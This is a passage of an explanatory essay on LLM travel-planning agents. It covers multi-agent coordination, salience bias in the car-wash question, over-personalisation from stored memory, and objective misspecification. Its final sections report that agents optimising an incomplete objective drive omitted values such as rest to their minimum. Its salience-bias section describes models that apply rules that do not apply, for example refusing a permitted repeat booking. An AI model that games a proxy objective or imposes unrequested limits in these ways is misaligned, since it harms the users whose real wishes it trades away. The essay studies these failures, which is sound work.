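A restaurant agent can avoid repeats by itself, but planners for different days can easily pick the same popular place. HiMAP-Travel's monitor checks every booking before it becomes final and rejects any that would exceed the budget or repeat a restaurant, so the planner has to choose again. The monitor handles one booking at a time, so two planners can't both spend the last $100. If a day's planner can't find anything suitable, it reports the problem and the coordinator can change the cities.

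An owner also needs enough information to fix a problem. In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026), the chance that a team's plan fails is the sum of two parts:

```
risk of failure  =  V(H) + e(H)
```

*H* is everything the coordinator knows, including the request and the specialists' reports. *V(H)* is the lowest risk anyone could achieve with that information, and *e(H)* is the extra risk from using it badly. A critic that rereads the reports can reduce *e(H)*, but reducing *V(H)* requires new information from the original records.

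Suppose the specialists for the Myrtle Beach trip report a flight for $640, a room for $520 and meals for $300. The total of $1,460 is $60 over the $1,400 budget. A critic can find the excess by adding up the prices, but it can't replace the room without seeing other listings. Ou and colleagues' notebook addresses this problem by giving the compiler the listings that the hotel agent rejected.

Short reports can be equally accurate and still differ in what they let the coordinator do. In Ao and colleagues' example, a service centre can handle eleven of its twelve appointments and needs an outside provider for the other. A specialist limited to a one-word answer can report either whether a particular provider is free or whether any provider is. A "yes" about the particular provider completes the plan, while a "yes" about any provider only tells the coordinator which record to open to find the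 name. Ao and colleagues prove that when reports are designed to complete as many plans as possible immediately, finishing the remaining plans can take any number of times as much work as it would under the best design.

HiMAP-Travel's results suggest that assigning shared rules to an owner can help with both kinds of requirement. Bui and colleagues compared it with DeepTravel, which uses the same model and tools but plans the whole trip in sequence. These are the averages over four runs on the test set:

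| Qwen3-8B (%) | Delivery | Commonsense micro | Hard micro | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTravel | 99.4 | 93.3 | 45.7 | 44.0 |
| HiMAP-Travel | 100 | 94.6 | 50.5 | 52.7 |

The sequential planner had particular trouble staying within budget on longer trips. On five-day trips, it was within budget 98% of the time on day one but only 42% on day five, compared with 91% for HiMAP-Travel. Evidently, a planner can also stop following a stated preference during a long run.

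Bui and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. On the validation set, the final pass rate fell from 52.8% to 43.2% without the monitor and to 39.8% without the coordinator. Removing the monitor made repeated restaurants much more common, and removing the coordinator put more plans over budget. The direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their size, because the final pass rates for the same two changes are 41.2% and 38.5% in another table in the paper, and the full system's budget pass rate is 71% in one table and 95% in another.

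A rule that applies across several agents' work can be broken when no agent is responsible for checking it, as happened with minimum stays. The monitor doesn't check them, and with the larger of the two models tested they had the lowest pass rate of the eight commonsense rules, at 87.4%. On one trip with two nights in Charlotte, the planners for the first and second nights booked different rooms, and the second room required a two-night stay, although either room would have been fine for both nights.

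Bui and colleagues propose that the monitor compare each room's minimum stay with the number of nights left in the city. That would catch the Charlotte mistake but miss the reverse case, in which the first planner books the room with the two-night minimum and the second planner then moves the traveller elsewhere. Having one agent choose the room for the whole stay would be safer.

However, making one agent responsible for a constraint does not guarantee that plans will satisfy it. Each day's planner can check a room's type in the listing without consulting the other planners, but only 42.9% of applicable plans in the validation set passed the room-type check.

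### When agent teams help or hurt

A team has to pass information from one agent to the next, and each handoff can leave something out. To test the effect of this, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, compared a team of agents to a single agent that followed the same sequence of subtasks on TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests. The single agent could see everything from the earlier steps, while each member of the team received only a summary from the one before. Both had the same limit on the total number of steps. The table shows the team's macro pass rate minus the single agent's, in percentage points.

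| Model | Commonsense | Hard constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +18.3 | +16.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.8 | −23.3 |

With the strongest model, the team wrote about five more plans that passed every commonsense rule and 42 fewer that passed every hard constraint. The gain could be due to chance, but the loss is too large for that. If this is a trade-off, it is the opposite of the one reported for EvoAgent.

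Yu and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula for each handoff:

```
gain  =  context removed  −  β × useful information lost
```

Removing context helps because irrelevant material distracts the next agent. The factor *β* is higher for stronger models, which are less easily distracted and make better use of details. The theory therefore predicts that the same summary can help a weak model and harm a strong one. If agents pass on everything, the team can reproduce the single agent's result exactly.

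The formula is hard to test precisely because Yu and colleagues did not measure *β*. They judged from the nature of each task how much information its handoffs need to carry. They treat commonsense rules as mostly local and hard constraints as global, and they list minimum stays among the hard constraints, although TravelPlanner counts them as common sense. The division is rough. Cuisine is a hard constraint that a planner can check locally, while the commonsense rules on sensible routes and repeated restaurants involve the whole trip. If lost information is the cause, compliance should fall more for the budget than for cuisine, and more for minimum stays than for the choice of city for one meal. Results for each rule would show whether that happened.

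Some of the advantage of teams may come from using more tokens (pieces of text) for reasoning. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens. The single agents did as well or better on questions that require combining several facts. Their theoretical argument is that a summary can't contain more information about the task than the material it summarises. They assume that the single agent uses its context perfectly, and they expect teams to become competitive when it doesn't.

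In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, removing irrelevant travel data from the input of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, raised its commonsense micro rate from 60.2% to 74.4% and its hard micro rate from 11.0% to 29.0%. Removing the data gave a single agent one of the main benefits of specialisation without any handoffs. A developer who wants to show that a team of specialists is worthwhile should therefore compare it with a single agent that has equally clean data and as much time to reason.

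*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) combines the two effects in a model of long tasks. An agent becomes less accurate as its context fills up. A fresh agent avoids that loss, but some accuracy is lost in the handoff. In the model, giving each step to a separate agent is more accurate than using one agent for tasks beyond a certain length, provided that the loss from a long context eventually exceeds the loss from one handoff. A three-day trip to one city may fall below that length while a seven-day trip to three cities exceeds it, so a developer should test the two kinds of trip separately.

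Stronger models may also need less help with planning. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares a single agent with a pair in which one agent plans and the other carries out the work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pair scored 6.8 points higher on a business system where tasks often involve several dependent records, but slightly lower on another with simpler tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the overall difference almost disappeared, and the single agent was cheaper. The paper suggests letting the main agent decide when to call a planner, so that simple tasks don't incur the extra cost.

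## Checking whether stated details crowd out unstated rules

A single agent can break a commonsense rule in its first draft. One possible reason is that language models give too much weight to the stated details of a request and too little to its implied requirements. The bias that Yuan and colleagues proposed for EvoAgent would be a special case of this. Because a mistake in a long plan can have many causes, researchers have mostly tested the broader explanation with questions of one or two sentences.

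### The car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four AI assistants whether they should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash their car. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opper AI then tried the question on 53 models, and only five answered correctly in repeated trials.

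The distance is stated and favours walking. The need to bring the car is unstated and rules walking out. To measure how much each one counts, Li and colleagues used seven open-weight models, whose internal probabilities anyone can read. They put the car wash at 100 metres, phrased the question in six ways, added the word "Final:" after each prompt and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

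```
score  =  log P("walk")  −  log P("drive")
```

A score of zero means the two answers are equally likely. Six of the seven models favoured walking on all six phrasings, with average scores from 2.2 (odds of about nine to one) to 13.8 (about a million to one). The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged −2.4, or about eleven to one in favour of driving. The results were similar for a petrol station 50 metres away and a tyre shop 80 metres away. Across all three scenarios, the six models got 9 of 108 prompts right and GPT-OSS-120B got 16 of 18.

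Li and colleagues then replaced either the distance or the purpose of the trip in the question with a blank, a vaguer phrase or a phrase with the opposite implication. Every change to the distance moved every model toward driving. Changes to the purpose had smaller effects and were in no consistent direction.

But the size of the difference depends heavily on the replacement. For Qwen3-32B, changing the distance had 29 times the effect of changing the purpose when the new phrases had opposite implications, but only six times when they were vague. "100km away" is a much more drastic edit than "not far from my home". Li and colleagues therefore rely on a different experiment for their main conclusion.

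### Scores at fourteen distances

They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is close. If a model treated the car's presence as a strict requirement, its car-wash score would be below zero at every distance. Instead, all seven models became gradually more likely to recommend driving as the distance grew, much as they did for the coffee shop.

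| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car-wash score at 10 m | First distance favouring driving, coffee | First distance favouring driving, car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | Never | 3 km |
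| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

The need for the car lowered each model's score by a roughly constant amount, which averaged between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. So the models did take this unstated requirement into account, but they weighed it against the distance instead of treating it as a feasibility rule that should always hold. GPT-OSS-120B got the right answer mainly because it hardly favoured walking even for a coffee 10 metres away, so a modest shift was enough to change its answer.

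These are scores for immediate answers, because the models had no chance to write out any reasoning first.

### Requirements that models miss and requirements that they invent

Li and colleagues also wrote a broader set of 500 prompts and tested 14 models on it. On the 142 basic questions with a hidden requirement, the models were right 84.2% of the time. Accuracy was only 61.5% when something had to be present at the destination, as with the car. For the other kinds of requirement, such as a service that a shop doesn't offer, average accuracy ranged from 81.7% to 93.3%. On 19 scenarios with three versions each, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 84.3% as the misleading detail became weaker.

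All of this fits the hypothesis, but a correct answer can be misleading. A model that always recommends driving would pass the car-wash question without considering the car. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the requirement, such as changing a couch to a lamp in a question about moving it. They had human raters confirm that the edit reversed the best answer. These are the results for five of the ten models they tested, and for the raters:

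| | Missed a requirement that applied (%) | Acted on a requirement that didn't apply (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 31 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 20 | 39 |
| Human raters | 4 | 10 |

All ten models made the second mistake more often than the first, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The car-wash type, where something has to be at the destination, was again the exception. The models missed that requirement 27% of the time, compared with 0 to 8% for the other types. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models said to drive only 46% of the time on average.

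Both mistakes have equivalents in travel plans. An agent misses a requirement if it flies the traveller home and leaves their car in Myrtle Beach. If the user has asked to eat at Exotic India every night and the agent refuses to book a second dinner there, it is applying a rule that no longer holds. A developer who tests only for the first mistake may make the second more common.

### Impossible tasks hidden among numbers

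*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *salience bias* for the tendency to work with prominent details and overlook what the task requires. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out, such as moving water with a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each request includes numbers that could prompt a calculation. The correct response is to point out the problem instead of providing a plan.

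Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight of the twelve models scored below 30%. These scores aren't estimates of how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues revised the prompts and selected versions that a strong model got wrong. The more informative result is that failures became more common in all four categories of task as the number of irrelevant figures rose.

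Some responses acknowledged the problem and then supplied a plan anyway. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 did this in 86.2% of the cases where it noticed the trap, excluding those where it correctly declined. With those included, the share is about 56%.

To test whether the models had the relevant knowledge, Wu and colleagues took such responses from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the task. Each model answered over 90% of these questions correctly. This is good evidence that a model can know a constraint and fail to act on it. But the original responses had all mentioned the problem, so the result may not hold for responses that didn't.

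A short instruction to check feasibility first also raised scores on SaliTrap. But every SaliTrap task is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would score perfectly. When Li and colleagues tried similar instructions on their pairs, only one of twelve combinations of model and prompt gave a reliable improvement, of about four points. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions did not change its accuracy when a requirement applied, and made it act on absent requirements about five points more often.

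The newest models in these two studies, from the first half of 2026, vary widely in how well they answer questions of the car-wash type. In the 500-prompt set, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 91.1% of these questions correctly, Claude Opus 4.6 80.6% and GPT-5.4 60.6%. Later models may do better, in part because their training data could include the original question and the discussion of it.

### Reasoning before and after the answer

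If the model knows the requirement but doesn't use it, writing down the goal before answering may help. Jo (2026) tested this in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the car wash at 100 metres and running each prompt 20 times. The main component tested was STAR, a job-interview format that has the model describe the situation, task, action and result in that order.

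| System prompt | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Role and facts about the user | 30 |
| Role and STAR | 85 |
| Role, STAR and facts about the user | 95 |
| All of these and retrieved background | 100 |

The facts about the user included the model of the car and that it was parked in the driveway. Supplying them helped much less than asking the model to state the task first. The model described the task as something that had to happen to the car in all 17 correct STAR answers, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones.

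A second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested the same four steps inside a commercial interview-coaching product's system prompt, which is more than 60 lines long. With the original ten-line prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials of a follow-up check. With the production prompt, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials for one user profile and 6 of 20 for another.

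Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its answer before its reasoning. A model generates text in order, so reasoning that comes after the answer can't change it. In a separate trial, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps and ended by telling the user to drive.

This is plausible, but the two prompts differ in more than the order of the answer. The long one also tells the model to play a job candidate and keep most answers to 30–60 words. In the condition with no correct answers, none of the 20 responses mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so late reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Removing only the answer-first instructions would be a better test. Jo also used only one question and one family of models, with extended thinking switched off.

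Whatever the cause, a reminder about commonsense rules that works in a ten-line test prompt may do nothing in the product's actual prompt.

### Preferences from earlier conversations

An assistant's memory is another source of explicit details. A stored preference appears in the model's input whether or not it suits the current request, and the user rarely says which preferences to ignore. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to fall asleep to.

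In their benchmark, RPEval, a model decides whether to ignore a preference, use it alongside general suggestions or let it determine the answer. When a single preference was irrelevant, people chose to ignore it 86% of the time. The models did so far less often:

- DeepSeek-V3: 38%
- GPT-4.1: 28%
- GPT-5: 12%
- Qwen2.5-7B: 6%

Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at this, although the smallest model had the lowest score. They attribute the problem to *attraction bias*, a tendency to reuse words already in the context. In one case, when a user asked for a gift for a cat, an unrelated preference made words such as "reunion" and "lively" more likely and pushed the answer toward a party theme.

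Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, looked for where the mistake happens. They used 690 requests with 3,557 stored preferences from two benchmarks, RPEval and BenchPreS. They first asked models only to label each preference "Apply" or "Suppress". Gemma-4-31B correctly labelled 99% of the BenchPreS preferences that it should suppress. When asked to write answers instead, it used many of those same preferences, and its answers scored 9.44 out of 10 for leakage, where 10 is worst.

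They then measured the log-odds of "Apply" against "Suppress" at the moment when the model chose a label, before it had written any answer. Three prompts differed only in what the model had to do afterwards:

1. Nothing.
2. Write the fixed phrase "Task completed."
3. Write a personalised answer.

Compared with the first prompt, the third moved the score toward "Apply" in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by between 0.3 and 5.2. The second moved it by between −1.1 and +0.2, so the extra step alone doesn't explain the shift. The models still ranked applicable preferences above inapplicable ones almost as well as before. Suppose an irrelevant preference scores −1 and a relevant one +3. A shift of 2.4 raises them to 1.4 and 5.4. The order is the same, but both scores are now positive, so the model applies both preferences. Jang and colleagues call this *apply bias*.

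All three prompts contained the same preferences, so the mere presence of their words can't explain the shift. Attraction bias could still account for mistakes that occur under every prompt. The two studies' results also differ on how well models judge relevance when they don't have to write an answer. Jang and colleagues' models correctly suppressed 56 to 81% of irrelevant preferences on RPEval, far more than Feng and colleagues' models. The newer study used different models and offered two labels instead of three, and either change could explain the difference.

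Jang and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they estimated the average shift on a separate set of requests and subtracted it from the score before the model picked a label. This raised Ministral-3-8B's rate of correct suppression on BenchPreS from 15% to 71%, but didn't change Gemma-4-31B's rate on one version of RPEval. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

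The other remedy is to make the decision in a separate call and pass the labels to the model that writes the answer. On BenchPreS, this greatly reduced leakage and usually improved the use of relevant preferences:

| Model | Leakage, one call → two calls | Use of relevant preferences, one call → two calls |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 9.33 → 2.71 | 7.05 → 8.31 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 9.04 → 3.32 | 7.16 → 8.39 |
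| Qwen3.5-27B | 9.51 → 1.84 | 7.85 → 8.75 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9.44 → 1.06 | 8.23 → 8.22 |

The reductions were smaller on RPEval, where the models' separate judgements were less accurate to begin with.

Feng and colleagues' remedy, RP-Reasoner, has the model consider how the user would have phrased the request if they had wanted a preference to count. Someone who wanted a party-themed present for their cat, for example, would probably have mentioned the party. The method combines this comparison with an estimate of what the user is likely to want in general. It raised the share of preferences handled correctly from 40% to 52%, and Feng and colleagues report that it resolved about 80% of a set of failures from a commercial assistant. Reminding the models to judge relevance had no benefit on RPEval, and on the commercial cases it lowered the share handled correctly from 55% to 24%.

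The type of memory system also affects over-personalisation. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that adding memory modules could increase it in some models and reduce it in others.

### Evidence that preferences don't always do harm

If explicit preferences always crowded out other considerations, adding them should make answers less accurate on every subject. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose et al., 2025) tested 21 models on ten existing benchmarks, adding preferences about how to explain the answer, such as how much jargon to use. Overall accuracy was 65.2% without preferences, 61.8% when the prompt included them and 60.1% when the model had to ask questions to discover them. Most of the loss (3.4 of 5.1 percentage points) therefore occurred without any extra conversation.

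The effect depended on the subject. Accuracy fell by 12.1% on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, but rose by 5.4% on CommonsenseQA. On average, it fell by 3.5% in mathematics and rose by 3.1% in social reasoning. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that training on mathematics makes models rely on a narrow range of solution methods, which a preference for a simpler explanation may disrupt. They also didn't try adding irrelevant text of the same length, so some of the loss could come from the longer prompt.

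The gain on CommonsenseQA is some evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because a preference for plain language doesn't push the model toward a wrong answer the way a short distance does.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models descriptions of the user's background and personality. On MMLU-Pro, a test of factual knowledge, the models' sycophancy, or willingness to change their answers to agree with the user, depended on whether the user challenged the answer. The descriptions did not systematically increase it. They made the models more likely to question the user's view of the problem when giving personal advice, but more open to the user's position in debates.

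These results suggest that information about the user can make a model more or less independent, depending on the task. They don't contradict the losses in mathematics, because they measure sycophancy rather than accuracy, in models given a personality profile instead of a list of wishes.

### From short questions to long plans

An experimenter can change one phrase in a short question and attribute any difference in the answer to that change. This is almost impossible with a complete itinerary, because changing the hotel also affects the budget and the route. The car-wash experiments use short questions, so they are good evidence that a stated detail can outweigh an unstated requirement and that a model can fail to apply knowledge it has.

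They provide much weaker evidence about how often stated details crowd out unstated rules in plans. A planning agent makes dozens of linked choices, and in many of them the user's wishes don't conflict with any rule. Some unstated rules are easy to follow, such as the one against repeating attractions, which GPT-4-Turbo never broke in sole-planning mode. And an agent that breaks a minimum stay may have misread the listing or forgotten it several steps later.

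The closest evidence from planning is Singh and colleagues' experiment with user profiles. The two models discussed earlier did slightly worse on commonsense rules, as expected if stated details crowd out unstated rules.

A developer also can't use short questions to learn why a shift would grow with more iterations. That requires varying the same details in tests of the agent itself, including tests where the agent must first use its tools to find the hidden requirement.

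### A test with a masked preference and a restated rule

A developer can adapt these methods to a rule that an agent often breaks. Suppose the agent books rooms whose minimum stay is too long, and the developer suspects that the user's demand for pet-friendly lodging is the reason. For the two-night trip to Myrtle Beach, the test asks for the cheapest suitable room from this list:

| Room | Price per night | Accepts pets | Minimum stay |
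|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | No | 5 nights |
| B | $120 | No | 2 nights |
| C | $130 | Yes | 5 nights |
| D | $150 | Yes | 2 nights |

Room D is correct, and an agent that overlooks minimum stays will choose room C. The developer runs five versions of the request:

1. **Original.** The user needs a room that accepts pets.
2. **Preference masked.** A neutral sentence of similar length replaces the one about pets. The correct choice is now room B, and overlooking the rule leads to room A.
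3. **Rule restated.** The original request also says that hosts refuse bookings shorter than the minimum stay.
4. **Filler added.** The original request has an irrelevant sentence of the same length in the same place.
5. **Rule removed.** Every minimum stay is one night. Room C is now correct, and an agent that still picks room D may be avoiding a restriction that no longer exists.

The choice of rooms matters because removing a preference usually makes a task easier. If most rooms without pets had short minimum stays, the agent would break the rule less often in version 2 even if the preference had never distracted it. With these rooms, an agent that ignores minimum stays makes the same mistake in both versions and saves the same $20 a night.

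The developer then compares how often the agent books a room with too long a minimum stay:

| Masking the preference | Restating the rule | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer violations | Fewer violations | The preference crowds out a rule that the agent can follow |
| No change | Fewer violations | The agent overlooks the rule whatever the user wants |
| Fewer violations | No change | The preference outweighs the rule even when the rule is explicit |
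| No change | No change | The cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in how the agent reads listings |

The version that restates the rule should be compared with version 4, because any added sentence might change the answer. Li and colleagues used the same control in their car-wash study. Stating the requirement raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points more than adding an irrelevant clause did. The gain was at most 7 points for seven of the ten models, which had missed fewer requirements to begin with.

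The developer needs many requests that vary the prices, the order of the rooms and the preferences. If the agent broke the rule on 40% of 60 original requests and 15% of 60 masked ones, the difference would be 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about ±15 if the two sets of results were independent. Using the same 60 trips in both versions will usually narrow the interval.

A program should score the answers, since each version has one correct room. A model acting as judge can make the error that version 5 is meant to detect. When Li and colleagues gave a GPT-5.4 judge the hidden requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in the versions where that requirement didn't apply.

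The test should use the full production prompt, with the restated rule where the developer would put it. If masking the preference changes the choice, the next step is to place the same four rooms in a complete planning task and score the choice in each draft. An effect that appears only in later drafts would suggest that the revision process is the cause, while one already present in the first draft would suggest the model or its initial prompt.

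## Setting an objective that does not trade the rules away

If an agent keeps breaking the same rule, the cause may be its *objective*, which is whatever the agent or its training process tries to optimize. A developer can set the objective through a score for choosing between drafts, a reward in training or an instruction to find the cheapest trip. When the objective omits a rule, following the rule doesn't help the agent meet the objective, and breaking it may.

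### What happens to an attribute that the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem mathematically. A person values several *attributes* of the world, and a machine changes the world on the person's behalf. The machine's objective includes only some of these attributes. Because resources are limited, the machine eventually can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

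Suppose a traveller has 12 hours a day for sights (*s*) and rest (*r*), and each extra hour of either is worth less than the one before:

```
hours available      s + r = 12
true value           √s + √r
agent's objective    s
```

| Hours of sights | Hours of rest | Agent's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 4.73 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 4.90 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 | 4.73 |
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 3.46 |

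The agent helps at first because the traveller began with plenty of rest and little sightseeing. At that point, more sightseeing adds value at a rate of 0.29 per hour, while the rest it replaces is worth only 0.17 per hour. The two rates are equal at six hours each, and every further swap of rest for sightseeing makes the plan worse for the traveller. The agent's score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the score sees steady progress.

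Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective is at its lowest possible value. This is why rest ends at zero. If any rest remained, the agent could raise its score by trading some of it for sightseeing, so it would not have settled.

Losing one attribute may not matter much, so their main theorem is about the person's total utility. Take any level of utility, however low. The machine will eventually push the person down to that level or below it under these conditions:

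- The objective omits at least one attribute that the person values.
- The objective and the person's utility are both continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes they include. More is always better, and small changes have small effects.
- For every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact. Roughly, this means that changing any attribute far enough makes the world either impossible or worse than that level.
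- An omitted attribute can fall far enough.
- The machine optimises completely, so its objective approaches the highest possible value.

The compactness condition is also necessary, because without it the guarantee doesn't hold for some incomplete objectives. The example of the 12-hour day illustrates the result about omitted attributes but not the full theorem, because rest can't fall below zero hours and so the outcome can't be worse than 3.46.

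Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to stop the machine from changing anything that its objective omits. Any increase in a suitable objective is then a real gain. In the example, the agent would have to leave the schedule alone, because all 12 hours are in use. The other is to revise the objective as the situation changes. The traveller could ask for more sights at first and stop the agent at six hours. For this to work reliably, the agent must act slowly enough for the person to react, waste nothing, and always work on the attributes that matter most at the time.

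An objective that includes every attribute can still lead to bad plans if it trades them off at the wrong rate. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove that, when the possible outcomes are bounded, even an objective that increases with every attribute can lead to the worst of the outcomes in which no attribute can be raised without lowering another. In their example, a restaurant agent that values both meals served and customer satisfaction gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

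The same can happen to the traveller. The objective 2*s* + *r* includes rest, but an hour of sights always scores twice as much as an hour of rest, so the agent still schedules 12 hours of sights. With the objective 2√*s* + √*r*, which also favours sights, the agent schedules 9.6 hours of sights and 2.4 of rest, for a true value of 4.65.

Cross and colleagues show that such harmful objectives exist, but not that developers are likely to choose them. They suggest limiting how hard a system optimises, for example with a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top share of options instead of always taking the best one. If the agent chose at random among schedules with 9 to 12 hours of sights, the traveller's average value would be 4.39 instead of 3.46.

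### Where the theorem fits planning agents poorly

Most commonsense rules are pass-or-fail, whereas the theorem assumes that value changes smoothly. For example, an agent either follows or breaks the rule that the traveller must be in the right city, so the developer gets no warning from a gradual decline.

Many stated preferences are pass-or-fail too, which is safer because the agent has no reason to keep changing a plan once it meets all the user's requirements. An instruction to find the cheapest trip has no such stopping point, so a developer shouldn't turn a user's limit into something to minimise.

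Some rules do not compete with preferences for the same resources. Visiting two different museums may cost no more than visiting the same one twice, in which case an agent that minimizes cost saves nothing by repeating a museum.

The theorem also describes complete optimisation, and five rounds of rewriting by EvoAgent fall far short of that. In the 12-hour example, an agent that stops early may stop before it does any harm. Yuan and colleagues' result resembles the example, since most of the early gains were in common sense and the reported decline came later. But the theorem doesn't predict when a decline will begin, so it can't show that a fifth iteration should do worse than a third. EvoAgent's task prompt probably also included an instruction to make plans in line with common sense, in which case its objective did not omit the rules completely.

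### A planner that only minimises cost

TravelPlanner's cheapest-option program is closer to the case the theorem describes, because it has a single objective and no general instruction about common sense. Xie and colleagues programmed it to choose the cheapest transport, restaurant and lodging, and to pick attractions at random. For longer trips, it selects the first cities in the search results. The table compares it with GPT-4-Turbo on the 180 validation requests, in the setting where the models were given all the travel data.

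| Planner | Plans delivered | Pass all hard constraints | Pass all commonsense rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest option | 180 | 68 (37.8%) | 0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, plain | 180 | 40 (22.2%) | 31 (17.2%) |
| GPT-4-Turbo with Reflexion | 145 | 72 (40.0%) | 11 (6.1%) |

The program scored higher than plain GPT-4-Turbo on stated preferences, although it did not read most of them. A third of the requests have no hard constraint except the budget, which suits a program that uses only prices.

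Although none of its plans followed every commonsense rule, they passed 74.4% of the individual checks, or about six of the eight rules per plan. GPT-4-Turbo's plans passed 80.4%. So, unlike the attributes in the theorem, the omitted rules did not all fall to their lowest value. Minimising cost probably makes plans more likely to break the rules that cost money to follow and does not affect most of the others.

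The last row is for Reflexion, a strategy in which a model reflects on its failed attempts before trying again. In Xie and colleagues' version, the agent can also use a tool to find out what a day's plan costs. It has no similar tool for commonsense rules, although its prompt, unlike the plain one, includes an instruction to vary meals and attractions.

With Reflexion, 32 more plans met every hard constraint, but the number that followed every commonsense rule fell by 20, from 31 to 11. That fall is statistically significant regardless of how the results for individual requests pair up. Missing plans explain only part of it, since just 7.6% of the delivered plans passed every rule. The micro rate for delivered plans fell only from 80.4% to about 78%, so the violations were mainly spread over more plans.

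This fits the idea that an agent improves what it can measure. But Reflexion also changes how the model reasons and how much text it handles. Reflexion also didn't help GPT-3.5-Turbo, which met every hard constraint in 2.8% of plans with or without it. A fairer test would give one group of agents the cost tool, another a tool that counts broken rules, and a third both.

### Weighted sums and limits

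A developer who includes both kinds of requirement has to decide how they combine. Suppose an agent has two drafts for a request with eight commonsense rules and five wishes:

| | Rules followed | Wishes met | Average of the two shares | All checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 8 of 8 | 3 of 5 | 80% | 11 of 13 |
| Plan B | 6 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 87.5% | 11 of 13 |

Plan B scores higher in a weighted sum that gives each share equal weight. The plans tie if every check counts equally, so the meaning of "equal weights" depends on how the developer scales the scores. Plan A is selected under a limit that allows no broken rules.

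The developer could instead put more weight on the rules. Plan A wins if the rules carry more than about 62% of the total weight. But a plan that followed seven rules and met all five wishes would still beat plan A at that weight. To guarantee that no number of wishes outweighs a single rule, the rules' share has to exceed 8/9, or about 89%, when there are eight rules, and 21/22, or about 95%, when there are 21. A developer who relies on weights must recalculate them whenever the number of rules changes, while a limit stays the same.

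A limit can also work well when it is only a rough guess. If the traveller with 12 hours insists on at least five hours of rest, an agent that maximizes only sightseeing will schedule seven hours of sights and five of rest. The true value is 4.88, close to the best possible 4.90. Any minimum between three and nine hours gives at least 4.73. The traveller needs to know only roughly when they would be too tired, not exactly how much sightseeing an hour of rest is worth.

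The agent needs a fallback for when every draft breaks a limit, such as choosing the draft with the fewest serious violations and telling the user about them. Limits suit feasibility rules better than customs. If plan B only repeats a restaurant and an attraction, for example, there may be no reason to reject it.

### A reward that counts preferences once the rules hold

Developers can build a similar priority into training. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TourPlanner*, use reinforcement learning to train a model that refines travel plans. Their names for the two kinds of requirement are confusing beside TravelPlanner's. Their "hard" constraints are mostly commonsense rules, such as not repeating restaurants, and their "soft" ones include the user's budget and preferences. The reward is:

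```
reward  =  2η  +  gate × soft score

gate    =  1 / (1 + e^(−28 × (η − 0.75)))
```

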